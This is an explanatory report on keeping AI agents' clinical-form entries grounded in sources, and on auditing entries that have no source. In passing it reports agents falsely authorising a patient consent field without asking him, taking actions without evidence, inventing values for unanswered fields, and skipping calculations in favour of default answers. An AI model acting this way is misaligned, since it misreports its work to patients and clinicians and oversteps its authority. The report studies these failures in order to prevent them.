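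Exact matching can reject sound evidence. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a check of 5.4 million quotations that a model had supplied as evidence for facts about plants and animals. The code found 90.12 percent of them word for word, but many of the others were also genuine. One kind of fact accounted for 37.1 percent of the misses because its evidence came from another part of the database, and some quotations failed only because of how the database stored quotation marks.

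Looser matching can accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), the share of unmatched evidence fell from 7.7 to 6.1 percent when the required similarity dropped from 80 to 70 percent. But "I can't afford the heating" and "I can afford the heating" differ by only two characters, so either threshold would accept one as a quotation of the other. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a better way to handle models that shorten or reword what they quote. The code first looks for an identical sentence in the source. If there is none, it looks for a source sentence that contains the model's text or appears within it, and links the evidence to that sentence.

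String matching can't establish that a passage supports an entry, because a genuine passage can still be misread. For example, "My nephew drove me last time" would pass any string check as evidence for "no transport problem". *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a filter that rejects any number missing from the model's prompt, and states that this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". In *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol for a study of clinical notes, code will discard any passage that isn't in the note, and the researchers will count misreadings of genuine passages as a separate kind of error.

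BatteryLake automatically checks only whether the quotation appears in the source. It relies on the model that proposed the value, and on reviewers who see the value next to its quotation, to judge whether the value follows from the quotation. Zhu and colleagues publish no error rates for the extracted facts, so their paper gives a clear rule but no evidence of how well it works.

### Who judges entailment

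A second model can judge whether a source entails an entry if its instructions correctly handle sources that don't mention the subject. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a model compare claims with evidence and return "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Under its prompt, evidence that doesn't mention a subject is always "insufficient", because without this rule a model tends to treat a missing mention as a contradiction. On a form, the same mistake would produce a "no" for a question the source doesn't address.

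The fact-checking rules in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* separate the proposer from the judge. An auditor reads each claim and its quotations, and code admits the finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's. The auditor must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. If no finding passes, the system abstains.

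Asking a model to check its own answers is less dependable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tests, measuring the error rate among the 80 percent of answers that each method rated most reliable. On one test, ranking answers by the average probability of their tokens gave an error rate of 36.9 percent, and self-checking cut it to 27.1 percent. On the other, self-checking cut the rate only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent, and another score based on token probabilities did better, at 37.5 percent.

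### From passage to entry

For a care assessment, the constraint could become six steps:

1. **Find candidate passages.** The agent searches the transcript, chart and questionnaires for anything that bears on the field, and keeps passages that conflict with each other.
2. **Propose a value with its quotation.** If the agent finds no passage, it proposes no value.
3. **Check the quotation.** Code looks for it in the named source and rejects the proposal if it isn't there.
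4. **Check the speaker and date.** "So you're managing all right for food" is no evidence if the care manager said it and the patient never replied. A note from 2021 doesn't establish where somebody lives now.
5. **Test entailment.** A second model or a person reads the form's exact question, the proposed value, and the passage with the lines around it. The surrounding lines would show, for example, whether the patient corrected herself. The judge should not see the patient's age, ethnicity or insurance, which could make a weak passage look sufficient.
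6. **Enter, ask or explain.** If the proposal passes every check, the agent enters the value with its quotation. If it fails and the patient is still on the phone, somebody asks her. Otherwise the agent records why the answer is unknown.

When sources disagree, BatteryLake shows a reviewer both values and the quotation for each. A clinic could do the same when an old note and a recent call conflict.

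In the running example, the agent finds one passage about transport, "My nephew drove me last time", and might propose "no problem". The quotation is in the transcript, the patient said it, and the call is recent, but the proposal fails at step 5 because one lift doesn't show whether a lack of transport has made her miss appointments or errands in the past year. For food security, the agent finds nothing at step 1. If it invented a quotation such as "I've got plenty in the cupboard", code would reject it at step 3.

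The last column of the table supposes that the care manager phones again and asks the transport question.

| Part of the record | Transport | Food security | Transport, after a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Not asked | Not asked | Problem |
| Supporting passage | None | None | The question, and the reply "Yes, I missed the eye clinic in May" |
| Speaker and date | None | None | Patient, second call |
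| Related remark | "My nephew drove me last time" | None | "My nephew drove me last time" |
| Next step | Ask on the next call | Ask on the next call | Offer help with transport |

The procedure cannot detect an error in the source itself, such as a word the transcription software dropped. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit when a web page is wrong, but note that recording the source at least shows where the error came from.

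### Unknown values and refusals that software can read

Every closed-choice field should permit an unknown value so that the procedure can record its negative results. Usman proposes a program that scans a schema and flags any required closed-choice field without one. A clinic could easily run it before giving the form to an agent. Usman's claim that the program would have caught every case of 100 percent fabrication in the study is too strong. Six open-weight models also fabricated every time when the schema offered an unknown value, and the program would not have flagged that schema.

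A clinic cannot add an option to a form that belongs to an insurer or a government agency. If the agent refuses in prose, the receiving program fails, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". Of the model and format combinations in the study, only GPT-5.5 with an unknown value available entirely avoided both fabrication and broken output.

Usman recommends refusals that software can read, like those Claude Opus 4.8 gave on the customer-support tickets. The receiving program could then send the form to a person instead of reporting a crash. A clinic should define the refusal format itself and test that its software accepts it.

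### Gates that block unsupported output

A gate is a separate program that decides whether a model's answer may go any further. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested one that combines three measures, each between 0 and 1. *A* is how far three answers to the same question agree, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source. The gate blocks the answer if

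1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55.

Hintsanen compared the gate with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. The gate never blocked an answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through definite answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 70 percent of the time, because each model picked one source and kept to it. The instruction stopped those answers, but it also made both models leave one of the ten answerable questions blank. Using both gave 96 to 98 percent correct results, though for these two models that was no better than the instruction alone.

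The gate helped the weakest model most. On 100 further questions with no source, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times under the instruction and 100 times with the gate.

The formula has a serious flaw when applied to forms. An answer with no source has *C* = 0, but if the model repeats it every time, *A* and *P* are both 1 and the score is 0.33, which is enough to pass the gate. Prose answers usually vary too much for this to happen. But an agent that has to choose "yes" or "no" for food insecurity, and has a strong demographic prior, could easily give the same answer every time. Every entry must therefore have a source, however consistent the model's answers are.

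Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, required citations in a system that answers questions about US taxes from 298 official documents. The system abstains if no passage is similar enough to the question. Code rejects any answer with a paragraph that lacks a properly formatted citation, and the system abstains after repeated failures.

On 55 test questions, every accepted answer had correctly formatted citations, but a human check found that the cited text fully supported the claim only 94.5 percent of the time. The system abstained in 88 percent of cases where the documents held no answer. Its similarity test measures whether a passage is on the right subject, which the remark about the nephew is, so a gate of this kind might well let an agent answer the transport question from that remark.

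### Checks at the moment of action

A check on the finished form can come too late if the agent has already made a referral or told a clinic something untrue. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses software to check each action as the agent takes it. In each of its 47 simulated cases, which are built from real ones, an agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers to help a patient obtain something such as a walker. For each action, the software tests whether the agent has the necessary permission and whether the facts it uses come from a source it has already confirmed. The benchmark needs no language model as a judge, unlike CHI-Bench, an earlier set of 75 simulated managed-care tasks.

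Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts and achieved everything the case required in 921. In 254 of those 921 (28 percent), the agent broke at least one rule, and 126 of the 254 included an action or message without evidence. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6 percent of its attempts, but in only 52.5 percent did it achieve them without breaking a rule.

One case closely resembles filling in a social field without asking the patient. The patient wanted a mobility scooter, and a consent form had a field confirming that he had reviewed when his permission would end and how to withdraw it. Claude Opus 5 entered "true" without asking him. All 16 attempts that achieved the required outcomes, regardless of model, included a false authorisation on that form, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have counted them all as successes.

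Agents could open a guide to obtaining consent, but 29 percent of the runs in which they did still had a permission violation, compared with 39 percent of the runs in which they didn't. The agents chose whether to open the guide, so the guide may not have caused the difference.

The benchmark shows that software can detect unsupported actions as they happen. The violations it counted were actions that went ahead, so it doesn't show that blocking such actions would make agents ask the patient. Vasudevan and colleagues plan to test whether requiring agents to cite evidence or check permission reduces violations.

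Their software also has a complete list of the facts in each case and who can confirm them, which a clinic does not have. A clinic's record system could enforce a simpler rule by refusing to save any value that lacks a quotation from a named source.

### Perfect scores on synthetic forms

Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CLAIRE*, tested a system for health-care forms with four roles:

- The Selector finds the visible fields and any that appear only after a certain answer.
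- The Filler matches values in the patient's or provider's record to those fields.
- The Validator checks required fields, permitted options, formats, ranges and the order of dates.
- The Error Corrector may reformat a value or use a correction that is already in the record, after which the Validator checks again.

The system blocks any form with an unresolved problem and passes it to staff. It also logs each step.

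The researchers generated 500 records for five kinds of form, including patient intake and insurance claims. They made a second copy of the records, the stress suite, and planted errors in three of the five kinds of form, such as invalid provider numbers, reversed dates and negative amounts. They ran the full system and five simpler alternatives on all 1,000 records, using four versions of each form's layout and labels, for a total of 24,000 episodes. An episode succeeded only if every expected field was correct and no validation error remained.

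| System | Success, clean records | Success, stress suite |
|---|---|---|
| Full CLAIRE | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CLAIRE without the Validator | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| One step that uses the schema | 0.518 | 0.350 |
| Matching exact field identifiers | 0.389 | 0.263 |
| CLAIRE without the schema | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Matching visible labels only | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The full system also scored 1.000 for field accuracy and for completion of required fields. Removing the Validator made no difference on clean records but halved success on the stress suite. The two suites differ only in the planted errors, so the size of that drop depends on how many records the researchers chose to corrupt. They also chose errors that their rules could recognise, and stored the correct values in the records for the Error Corrector to use.

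These results are weak evidence about filling in a form from an interview. The records were synthetic and structured, with every value already in a labelled slot, so the system never had to decide what a remark meant. Keerthana and Gupta also state that no language model authorised an entry. They prompted a small Qwen model in each role, but fixed rules did the matching and checking, and the model's replies controlled nothing. In a separate test, they let two larger Qwen models match values to fields directly. Given only the labels, those models succeeded in 23 and 29 percent of stress episodes. With the schema and the stored corrections, they reached 90 and 84 percent.

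In another simulation, closer to the problem of unasked questions, Keerthana and Gupta removed the stored corrections from some records and the clinical reason from some requests for insurance approval. The system blocked 31.4 percent of the 2,000 episodes and let no unsupported case through as complete. It could detect the missing information because a slot in the record was empty, but a transcript has no slot for food that would show an agent that nobody had asked about it.

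The Validator wouldn't catch an invented social fact such as "no food insecurity", because that entry is a permitted option in the correct format. The rule that the Filler may use only values from the source would stop it, but when the source is an interview, somebody still has to judge what it supports.

### Passing uncertain entries to staff

Most of these systems send difficult cases to a person, but human checks also have limits. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project in Taiwanese hospitals in which a model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers told the model to use only the values supplied and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.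 A clinic could treat social questionnaires the same way. If a patient ticks an answer on a tablet, ordinary code can copy it into the form, and the agent would only have to handle answers given in conversation.

Reviewers do better if they know what to look for. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, people checked a model's explanations against patients' records, looking specifically for invented social facts. If an explanation mentioned homelessness, for example, they confirmed that somebody had documented it and the model had not inferred it from demographics. Looking up the original notes for every field would take a busy clinic a long time. BatteryLake shortens the task by putting the value, quotation, source and confidence score in one row, and it almost always sends its most important fields to a reviewer.

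The arithmetic behind that arrangement holds only if reviewers are always right. The clinicians Xie et al. interviewed expected their colleagues to rely on a system's suggestions, and a reviewer who approves every entry adds no protection. A clinic could test for this by occasionally inserting an entry with a bad quotation and counting how many reviewers notice.

### How many fields to fill

A system that fills fewer fields can usually make fewer mistakes in them. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of questions a model answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A developer can plot risk against coverage by gradually lowering the confidence the system requires to fill a field.

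As an invented example, suppose a clinic has 1,000 social-determinant fields. For 500 of them, the patient answered the question, and the agent records 490 of those answers correctly. For another 200, there is only a related remark, like the one about the nephew, and 70 percent of the agent's guesses are correct. For the other 300, there is no answer or related remark, and 60 percent of its guesses are correct.

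| Fields the agent fills | Coverage | False entries | Ungrounded entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the patient answered | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Also those with a related remark | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| All of them | 100% | 19% | 51% |

The last two columns are shares of the filled fields. When coverage rises from 70 to 100 percent, 40 percent of the added entries are false, although the overall share of false entries rises only from 10 to 19 percent. The last column rises much faster because it also counts true guesses, which have no source. A clinic that measures risk only by the share of false entries would accept many more entries than the grounding constraint allows.

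Zhu and colleagues use the same quantities to plan human review. If the system accepts its most confident entries and a reviewer corrects the rest perfectly, the share of all fields that end up wrong is coverage multiplied by risk. In the second row, that is 70 percent of 10 percent, or 7 percent, and the reviewer checks 300 fields.

Published figures for this trade-off need checking. *Beyond Logprobs* reports 99.1 percent accuracy on invoice fields when its system accepts the 80 percent of values with the highest confidence scores, and 73.3 percent when it accepts them all. Those numbers can't all be right. If 73.3 of every 100 values are correct, a system that accepts 80 of them can be at most about 92 percent accurate, even if it ranks every correct value above every wrong one. The paper's abstract attributes the 99.1 percent to "the top confidence band", which may be less than 80 percent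 of the values.

Abstaining more doesn't always reduce errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented citations. One tool wrongly flagged 5.1 percent of genuine citations when it had to judge every entry and 5.6 percent when it could abstain. In the same benchmark, rewording the prompt raised a Claude Sonnet model's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0 to 8.7 percent. A clinic that edits its prompt should therefore measure coverage and risk again.

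An agent can sometimes give a less specific answer instead of leaving a field blank. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found, in one comparison on long written answers, that making doubtful statements vaguer produced fewer errors than deleting them at every level of coverage. This is another reason to put a free-text note beside a closed-choice field. In the note, an agent could record that the nephew gave one lift, without claiming more.

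### What the rules cost

Every safeguard here will sometimes leave a field blank when the patient did answer. A string check may fail because the transcript has an odd character, or a cautious judge may reject a clear but informal reply. If a woman says she skips dinner so her children can eat, and the agent records "not asked" because nobody read out the official question, she may miss a referral she needs. "Not asked" may be the correct entry for that question, but her statement should still reach a nurse the same day. Clinics should count needless blanks as errors, or developers will have no reason to reduce them.

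Leaving fields blank when they have no source also means asking patients more questions. The five unasked fields in the example could add several minutes to a four-minute call, and some patients find questions about money or safety at home intrusive. Recording the reason for each blank reduces this burden. A patient who declined to answer last week doesn't need the same question from the next caller, and one who answered it at another clinic may only need to confirm that nothing has changed.

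Targets for complete forms can undermine the other rules because they reward guessing, as does a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose care managers asked 70 percent of the social questions, every patient answered, and the charts contain no further answers. If a manager requires concrete answers in 95 percent of fields, the agent can comply only by filling at least 25 percent of the fields without a source.

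A clinic can avoid this by counting "not asked" as a valid way to complete a field and basing its target on the share of patients who were asked. Then the only way to improve the figure is to ask more patients.

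## Finding ungrounded entries in finished records

Many clinics will have records from agents that stored no quotations, and even an agent that must quote its sources will misread some of them. Auditors can look for ungrounded entries afterwards, but they first need a scoring method that can count a blank as correct.

### Scoring blank fields

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench. Both give a model a document and a schema, then compare its output with a correct record in which some fields are null because the document lacks the information to fill them.

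*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three errors a model can make: entering the wrong value (an accuracy error), leaving out a value that the document contains (an omission), and entering a value where the correct record has null (a hallucination).

Their headline scores combine these errors with formatting failures. Six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic filled in forms from 35 documents and got 4.6 percent of fields right overall, but 72.9 percent when only outputs that fit the schema were counted. Most of the gap came from a financial form with 369 fields, for which no model produced valid output. Neither figure shows how often a model filled a field that should have stayed blank.

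*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including tax forms and health insurance payment notices. It published the score for every combination of a correct entry and a system's entry.

| Correct record | System's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The same value | Correct |
| Value | A different value | Error |
| Value | Null, or no entry | Error (omission) |
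| Null | Null, or no entry | Correct |
| Null | A value | Error (hallucination) |

A system gets the same credit for leaving an unanswerable field blank as for filling an answerable one correctly, and a guess in an unanswerable field always counts against it. But wrong values, omissions and made-up entries all count equally against the total score, so a clinic cannot tell from the total whether its agent leaves out too much or makes things up.

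For some checkboxes on scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues use an optional rule that accepts either "false" or null when the box is blank. This makes little difference on a drilling permit, but it would be unsafe in a care assessment because it would treat "no" and "not asked" as the same answer to a social question.

Zhang and colleagues describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. In one example, a payment notice gave a status, such as "approves" or "denies", for each claim but not for the individual services within it. One commercial system copied the claim's status into the blank service fields. An agent could make the same mistake on a care assessment by copying "lives with family" into a field about whether the patient has anyone to rely on.

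### Two rates on a ten-field record

A clinic needs two rates to describe the problem. The ungrounded share is the fraction of filled fields whose entries no source supports. The fabrication rate is the fraction of unanswerable fields in which the agent entered a concrete value. Neither rate counts a field marked "unknown" as filled.

The record below is invented. The patient's call answers seven of the ten questions and never touches on the other three.

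| Field | What the patient said | Agent's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | She quit in 2019 | Former smoker | Correct |
| Falls in the past year | None | None | Correct |
| Preferred language | Spanish | Spanish | Correct |
| Living situation | With her daughter | With family | Correct |
| Help with bathing | She doesn't need any | Not needed | Correct |
| Employment | She is retired, but her sister lost her job | Unemployed | Wrong value |
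| Loneliness | "Often" | Not asked | Omission |
| Food security | Nothing | No problem | Invention |
| Transport | Nothing | No problem | Invention |
| Financial strain | Nothing | Not asked | Correct unknown |

The agent filled eight fields, but its entries for employment, food security and transport have no support, so the ungrounded share is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. It invented answers in two of the three unanswerable fields, so the fabrication rate is 2/3, or 67 percent. The employment error counts only toward the ungrounded share, because the patient did answer that question.

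Ordinary accuracy can make this record look much better. Suppose an auditor phones the patient and learns that they have enough food and reliable transport. Seven of the eight filled entries are then true, so accuracy is 88 percent. Another auditor might score only the seven questions that the original call answered and report 71 percent (5/7). That figure would be the same if the agent had invented nothing, because it leaves out the fields where invention is possible.

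Testing an agent on complete inputs reveals little about how often it invents missing information. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports that a check of 135 letters to insurers found no invented drugs, clinical values or trials. But the prompts had supplied the facts the letters needed, so the paper leaves open how often a model would invent them from incomplete records. A clinic that tests an agent only on thorough interviews would likewise learn little about how often it fills in answers the patient never gave.

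### Six ways to look

Some methods examine individual entries, and others estimate how often an agent invents them.

| Method | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the quotation | Stored quotations and the source | Invented quotations | Real quotations that don't support the entry |
| Judge whether the source supports the entry | The source and a second model | Inventions and some misreadings | Mistakes that both models make |
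| Delete the evidence and rerun | The agent and the relevant passages | Answers that persist without evidence | Misread passages |
| Change only the demographics and rerun | The agent and an editable chart | Answers that depend on the patient's group | Defaults that are the same for everyone |
| Repeat the same run | The agent | Unstable guesses | Guesses that come out the same each time |
| Compare rates of "unknown" | Forms that people completed | An agent that fills too many fields | Misread evidence, and often which entries are wrong |

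### Checking entries against the source

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a sequence of checks for clinical answers that come with quotations. The steps are to pick out the factual claims, check that each has a citation, use code to confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the source, and have a model judge whether the quotation fully supports the claim. An auditor can run the same checks on a form if the agent had to store a quotation with each entry.

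Without stored quotations, the auditor has to find the evidence afterwards, which is much harder. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each system could show where in the document a correct value came from. The best system scored 84.9 percent for naming the right page but only 46.4 percent for marking the right words. It was made by the company that built the benchmark. The general-purpose models and coding agents scored zero because they gave no locations.

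A simple keyword search is often enough to find entries for questions that nobody asked. If the transcript of a four-minute call never mentions food, meals, groceries or hunger, the auditor has good reason to suspect any concrete entry about food. The search can still miss an indirect answer, such as "the cupboard's bare by the twentieth", so somebody should read the transcript before deleting the entry.

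A model judge can evaluate entries by meaning. The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), like LLMpedia's, has a separate label for claims the reference never mentions, however plausible. It also treats certainty as part of the claim, so a definite entry fails if the reference mentions it only as a possibility.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) is more lenient and accepts "a medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw", though its judge must still reject unmentioned tests and drug doses. This rule may suit a note that translates symptoms into medical language, but it is too loose for social-determinant fields.

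Checking an entry against the rest of the chart is less useful for these fields. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that caught a note in which somebody had changed pneumonia to tuberculosis and one antibiotic to another. The system could catch these changes because the patient's structured record listed the original diagnosis and drug. If nobody has asked a patient about food, the chart contains nothing to contradict "no food insecurity". An audit of social fields must therefore flag entries that the source does not address, as well as those it contradicts.

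### How accurate the judges are

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built about 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was clean and the other contained a single planted error. Eight versions of a model judge read each note with the transcript of the visit. The judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in 50 to 63 percent when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent.

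An invented entry is an added fact, so these judges should be better at finding inventions than at finding answers an agent overlooked. A clinic that relied only on these judges might remove many false entries but leave most needless "not asked" entries in place.

Those percentages are also an upper limit for a real audit, which has no clean copy for comparison. Fox and colleagues therefore ran their best judge on single texts in which physicians had already labelled the errors. It caught 51.3 percent of the 156 flawed texts when they set it to flag no more than 10 percent of the 144 correct ones. The judge had no source document, so it had to recognise clinical mistakes from the text alone. Checking an entry against a transcript is a different task and may be easier.

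Small changes to the judge brought little improvement. Asking it eight times instead of once added 3 to 8 percentage points on the pairs with added or altered facts. Telling it to check for completeness as well made it no better at distinguishing flawed from correct texts in the physician-labelled set. The share of flawed texts it flagged rose from 87.8 to 96.8 percent, but the share of correct texts it flagged also rose, from 52.8 to 72.9 percent.

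Changing the task helped more with missing facts. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. This caught 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of clean notes. A single prompt describing the same procedure caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. The best of the original eight judges had caught 8.3 percent and wrongly flagged 6.5 percent.

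*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a similar approach in which clinicians list the key facts that a hospital summary should include, and several models vote on whether each one is there. The models' verdicts agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The fields of a care assessment already form such a list. An auditor can use the models to check, for each field, whether the patient answered that question, which is a much narrower task than checking whether anything in the record is wrong.

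A model judge could rate whole documents much as clinicians do and still overlook one invented field in a long record. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, reports that Croxford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.818 between a model's ratings of record summaries and clinicians' ratings. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a model and a clinician gave scores within two points of each other in 23 of 30 assessments of factuality and 24 of 30 assessments of citation accuracy.

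Overall agreement between reviewers looks even better when errors are rare. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports a review of patient timelines in which 3.96 percent of events were errors. Agreement was 0.986 on the correct events but 0.669 on the errors. An auditor who pools the two will get a high figure even if reviewers often disagree about which entries are wrong.

Studies of individual claims are less reassuring. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested models that compared single sentences with five short passages from the guidelines. Only 44.7 to 50.6 percent of the sentences they rejected were real hallucinations, and two such checkers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.505. In *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,970 claims about clinical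 trials. BioBERT, a small specialised model, judged 80.2 percent of them correctly against the published results. Patients speak less formally than guidelines and trial reports are written, and no published study appears to have measured a judge's accuracy on social-determinant entries.

### Rerunning the agent

An auditor who can rerun the agent can test what an entry depends on by changing the input, for example by deleting the evidence. Suppose the auditor takes 40 calls in which patients answered the question about food, removes the question and answer from each, and reruns the agent. The correct entry is now "not asked" in all 40, so if the agent still enters a concrete answer in 10, its fabrication rate for that question is 25 percent.

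The auditor has to delete every mention of a fact, and people repeat themselves. Fox and colleagues found that 32 percent of the facts in their test notes appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact while keeping the note natural, and only 71 of those attempts passed their checks. If a patient twice mentions skipping meals and the auditor deletes only one mention, the agent may still be drawing on the other, so an unchanged entry doesn't show that the agent invented it.

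Deleting the evidence also fails to expose misreadings. An agent might enter "no transport problem" because of the remark about the nephew's lift. If it correctly enters "not asked" when that remark is deleted, this shows only that the original entry depended on the remark. A judge or a human reader still has to decide whether the remark justified the entry.

An auditor can also use the test for demographic priors proposed earlier, keeping the transcript the same and changing one fact in the chart, such as the patient's insurance. Some entries will change by chance, so the auditor also needs to rerun the agent with the original chart. Even the judges in the study by Fox and colleagues gave the same verdict on the same note in only 93.2 percent of repeat comparisons. If 12 percent of an agent's entries change when the insurance is changed, compared with 9 percent when the same chart is rerun,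 the insurance accounts for about 3 percentage points.

This test cannot detect an assumption that the agent applies to everyone. An agent that enters "steady place to live" for every patient will pass no matter how the auditor edits the chart. Deleting the evidence would reveal the assumption, so the two tests work better together.

In repeated sampling, the auditor runs the agent several times on the same unedited input and flags any field where the answers differ. This works when the model is unsure. If nobody has mentioned housing and the model gives "stable" a probability of 75 percent and "unstable" 25 percent, ten independent runs will all agree only about 6 percent of the time.

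Comparing repeated runs can miss an entry with no source if the model makes a strong assumption, because it will invent the same answer almost every time. If the model gives "stable" a probability of 97 percent, all ten runs will enter it 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). If the software always selects the most probable answer, the runs should all agree even when that probability is 75 percent. Meanwhile, a grounded entry based on an ambiguous reply may vary from run to run and be flagged.

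Using models from different developers helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues did this when they built their answer key, because models from the same family share mistakes. But models from different families can also share an assumption. The chatbots that compared two children's risk of obesity came from several developers, and they nearly always chose the low-income child. If they had been filling in a field about a real child, their agreement would not have been a source for the entry.

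### Comparing rates of "unknown"

An agent that invents answers will leave fewer fields unknown than the evidence warrants, even if its invented answers match each group's real rates, which keeps the totals of "yes" and "no" realistic. Comparing the agent's rate of unknown values with that of human interviewers can therefore catch this pattern when a comparison of "yes" rates would miss it.

*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* reports that across 42,464 emergency visits by patients with mental health conditions, the home environment was unclear or undocumented in 69 percent, nutrition in 80 percent and tobacco use in 34 percent. If an agent working from similar records left the home environment unknown in only 10 percent of cases, an auditor should check where the other answers came from.

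Those figures are a rough baseline, because a small Llama model sorted the text into categories, with an accuracy of 63 percent for home environment, and the "unclear" category also included answers that fit nowhere else. Emergency staff also have less time for social questions than a care manager on a scheduled call. The researchers took a useful precaution with social variables that were more than 60 percent missing. They added a separate yes-or-no variable for whether anyone had documented the answer, so that a missing answer would not count as a fact about the patient in their model.

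A clinic can get a better baseline by having people complete the form from a sample of the same transcripts. Suppose they mark 600 of 1,000 fields as unknown, and the agent marks 250. The agent must have filled at least 350 fields that the people marked as unknown. Some of those entries may be based on remarks that the people overlooked, but the auditor can start by checking these fields against the transcripts.

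### Why plausible inventions pass a plausibility check

Agents can audit records themselves, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, tested how well they do it. The benchmark includes eight auditing tasks built from real hospital records, spread over eight tables. The researchers planted three types of error:

- impossible values, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit;
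- records that conflict with or duplicate each other;
- demographic details that contradict other facts about the patient.

Three tasks covered one type of error each, and a fourth combined them. The other four used the same data but did not tell the agent which types to look for. To pass, an agent had to find every planted error, up to 69 of them, and at least 10 percent of the rows it flagged had to be real errors.

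Six agents attempted each of the eight tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed four, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol passed three each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed two each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed one. Agents usually failed because they overlooked subtle conflicts and duplicates. The pass mark is strict about missed errors, so an agent that failed may still have found most of them.

These errors were also visible in the data. A temperature of 370 degrees is impossible, and two conflicting dates of birth can't both be right. But an entry of "Steady place to live" conflicts with nothing else in the record and is true of most patients. An agent could pass all eight tasks and still be unable to tell whether anyone had asked the patient about housing, because that information is in the transcript, which the tables don't include.

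Invented entries may pass a plausibility check more easily than real answers. An agent that fills a field from an assumption tends to choose the most common value, whereas patients sometimes give unusual answers. An auditor looking for surprising entries might flag the record of a privately insured patient who said she was sleeping in her car, and accept an invented "steady place to live" in other patients' records.

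In another part of the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had to answer 51 questions about patients' records in one task. It skipped 24 of the calculations and instead entered the most frequent responses from the training examples. It got 27 of the 51 right, compared with 48 when the researchers divided the same questions among five tasks. Default answers like these look normal one at a time, and the same rule would produce them again on a second run.

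### What 648 flags contain

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most entries are grounded. Suppose a clinic has 7,000 entries, of which 5 percent are ungrounded. Its detector flags 90 percent of the ungrounded entries (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of the grounded ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 315 | 35 | 350 |
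| Grounded | about 333 | about 6,317 | 6,650 |
| Total | about 648 | about 6,352 | 7,000 |

Only 315 of the 648 flagged entries, or 49 percent, are ungrounded. The cardiology checkers were right about as often when they rejected a sentence. Deleting every flagged entry would remove more grounded entries than ungrounded ones, so someone has to review the flags.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common ungrounded entries are. With the same detector, 15 percent of flags would be correct if 1 percent of entries were ungrounded, and 82 percent would be correct if 20 percent were. A clinic should therefore audit its social-determinant fields separately from fields such as date of birth, where an agent rarely has to guess.

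A weaker detector, performing as the best judge did on the physician-labelled texts, would catch 51.3 percent of errors and raise false alarms on 10 percent of the rest. It would find about 180 of the 350 ungrounded entries and wrongly flag 665 others, so about one flag in five would be correct.

The share of flagged entries is also a poor estimate of the ungrounded share. Here the detector flags 9.25 percent of entries, almost twice the true figure. If the clinic knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this:

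true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05.

To learn those two numbers, the clinic also has to check some unflagged entries by hand, because the flagged entries don't include the 35 ungrounded ones that the detector missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged entries would contain only about three of them.

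### What human reviewers catch

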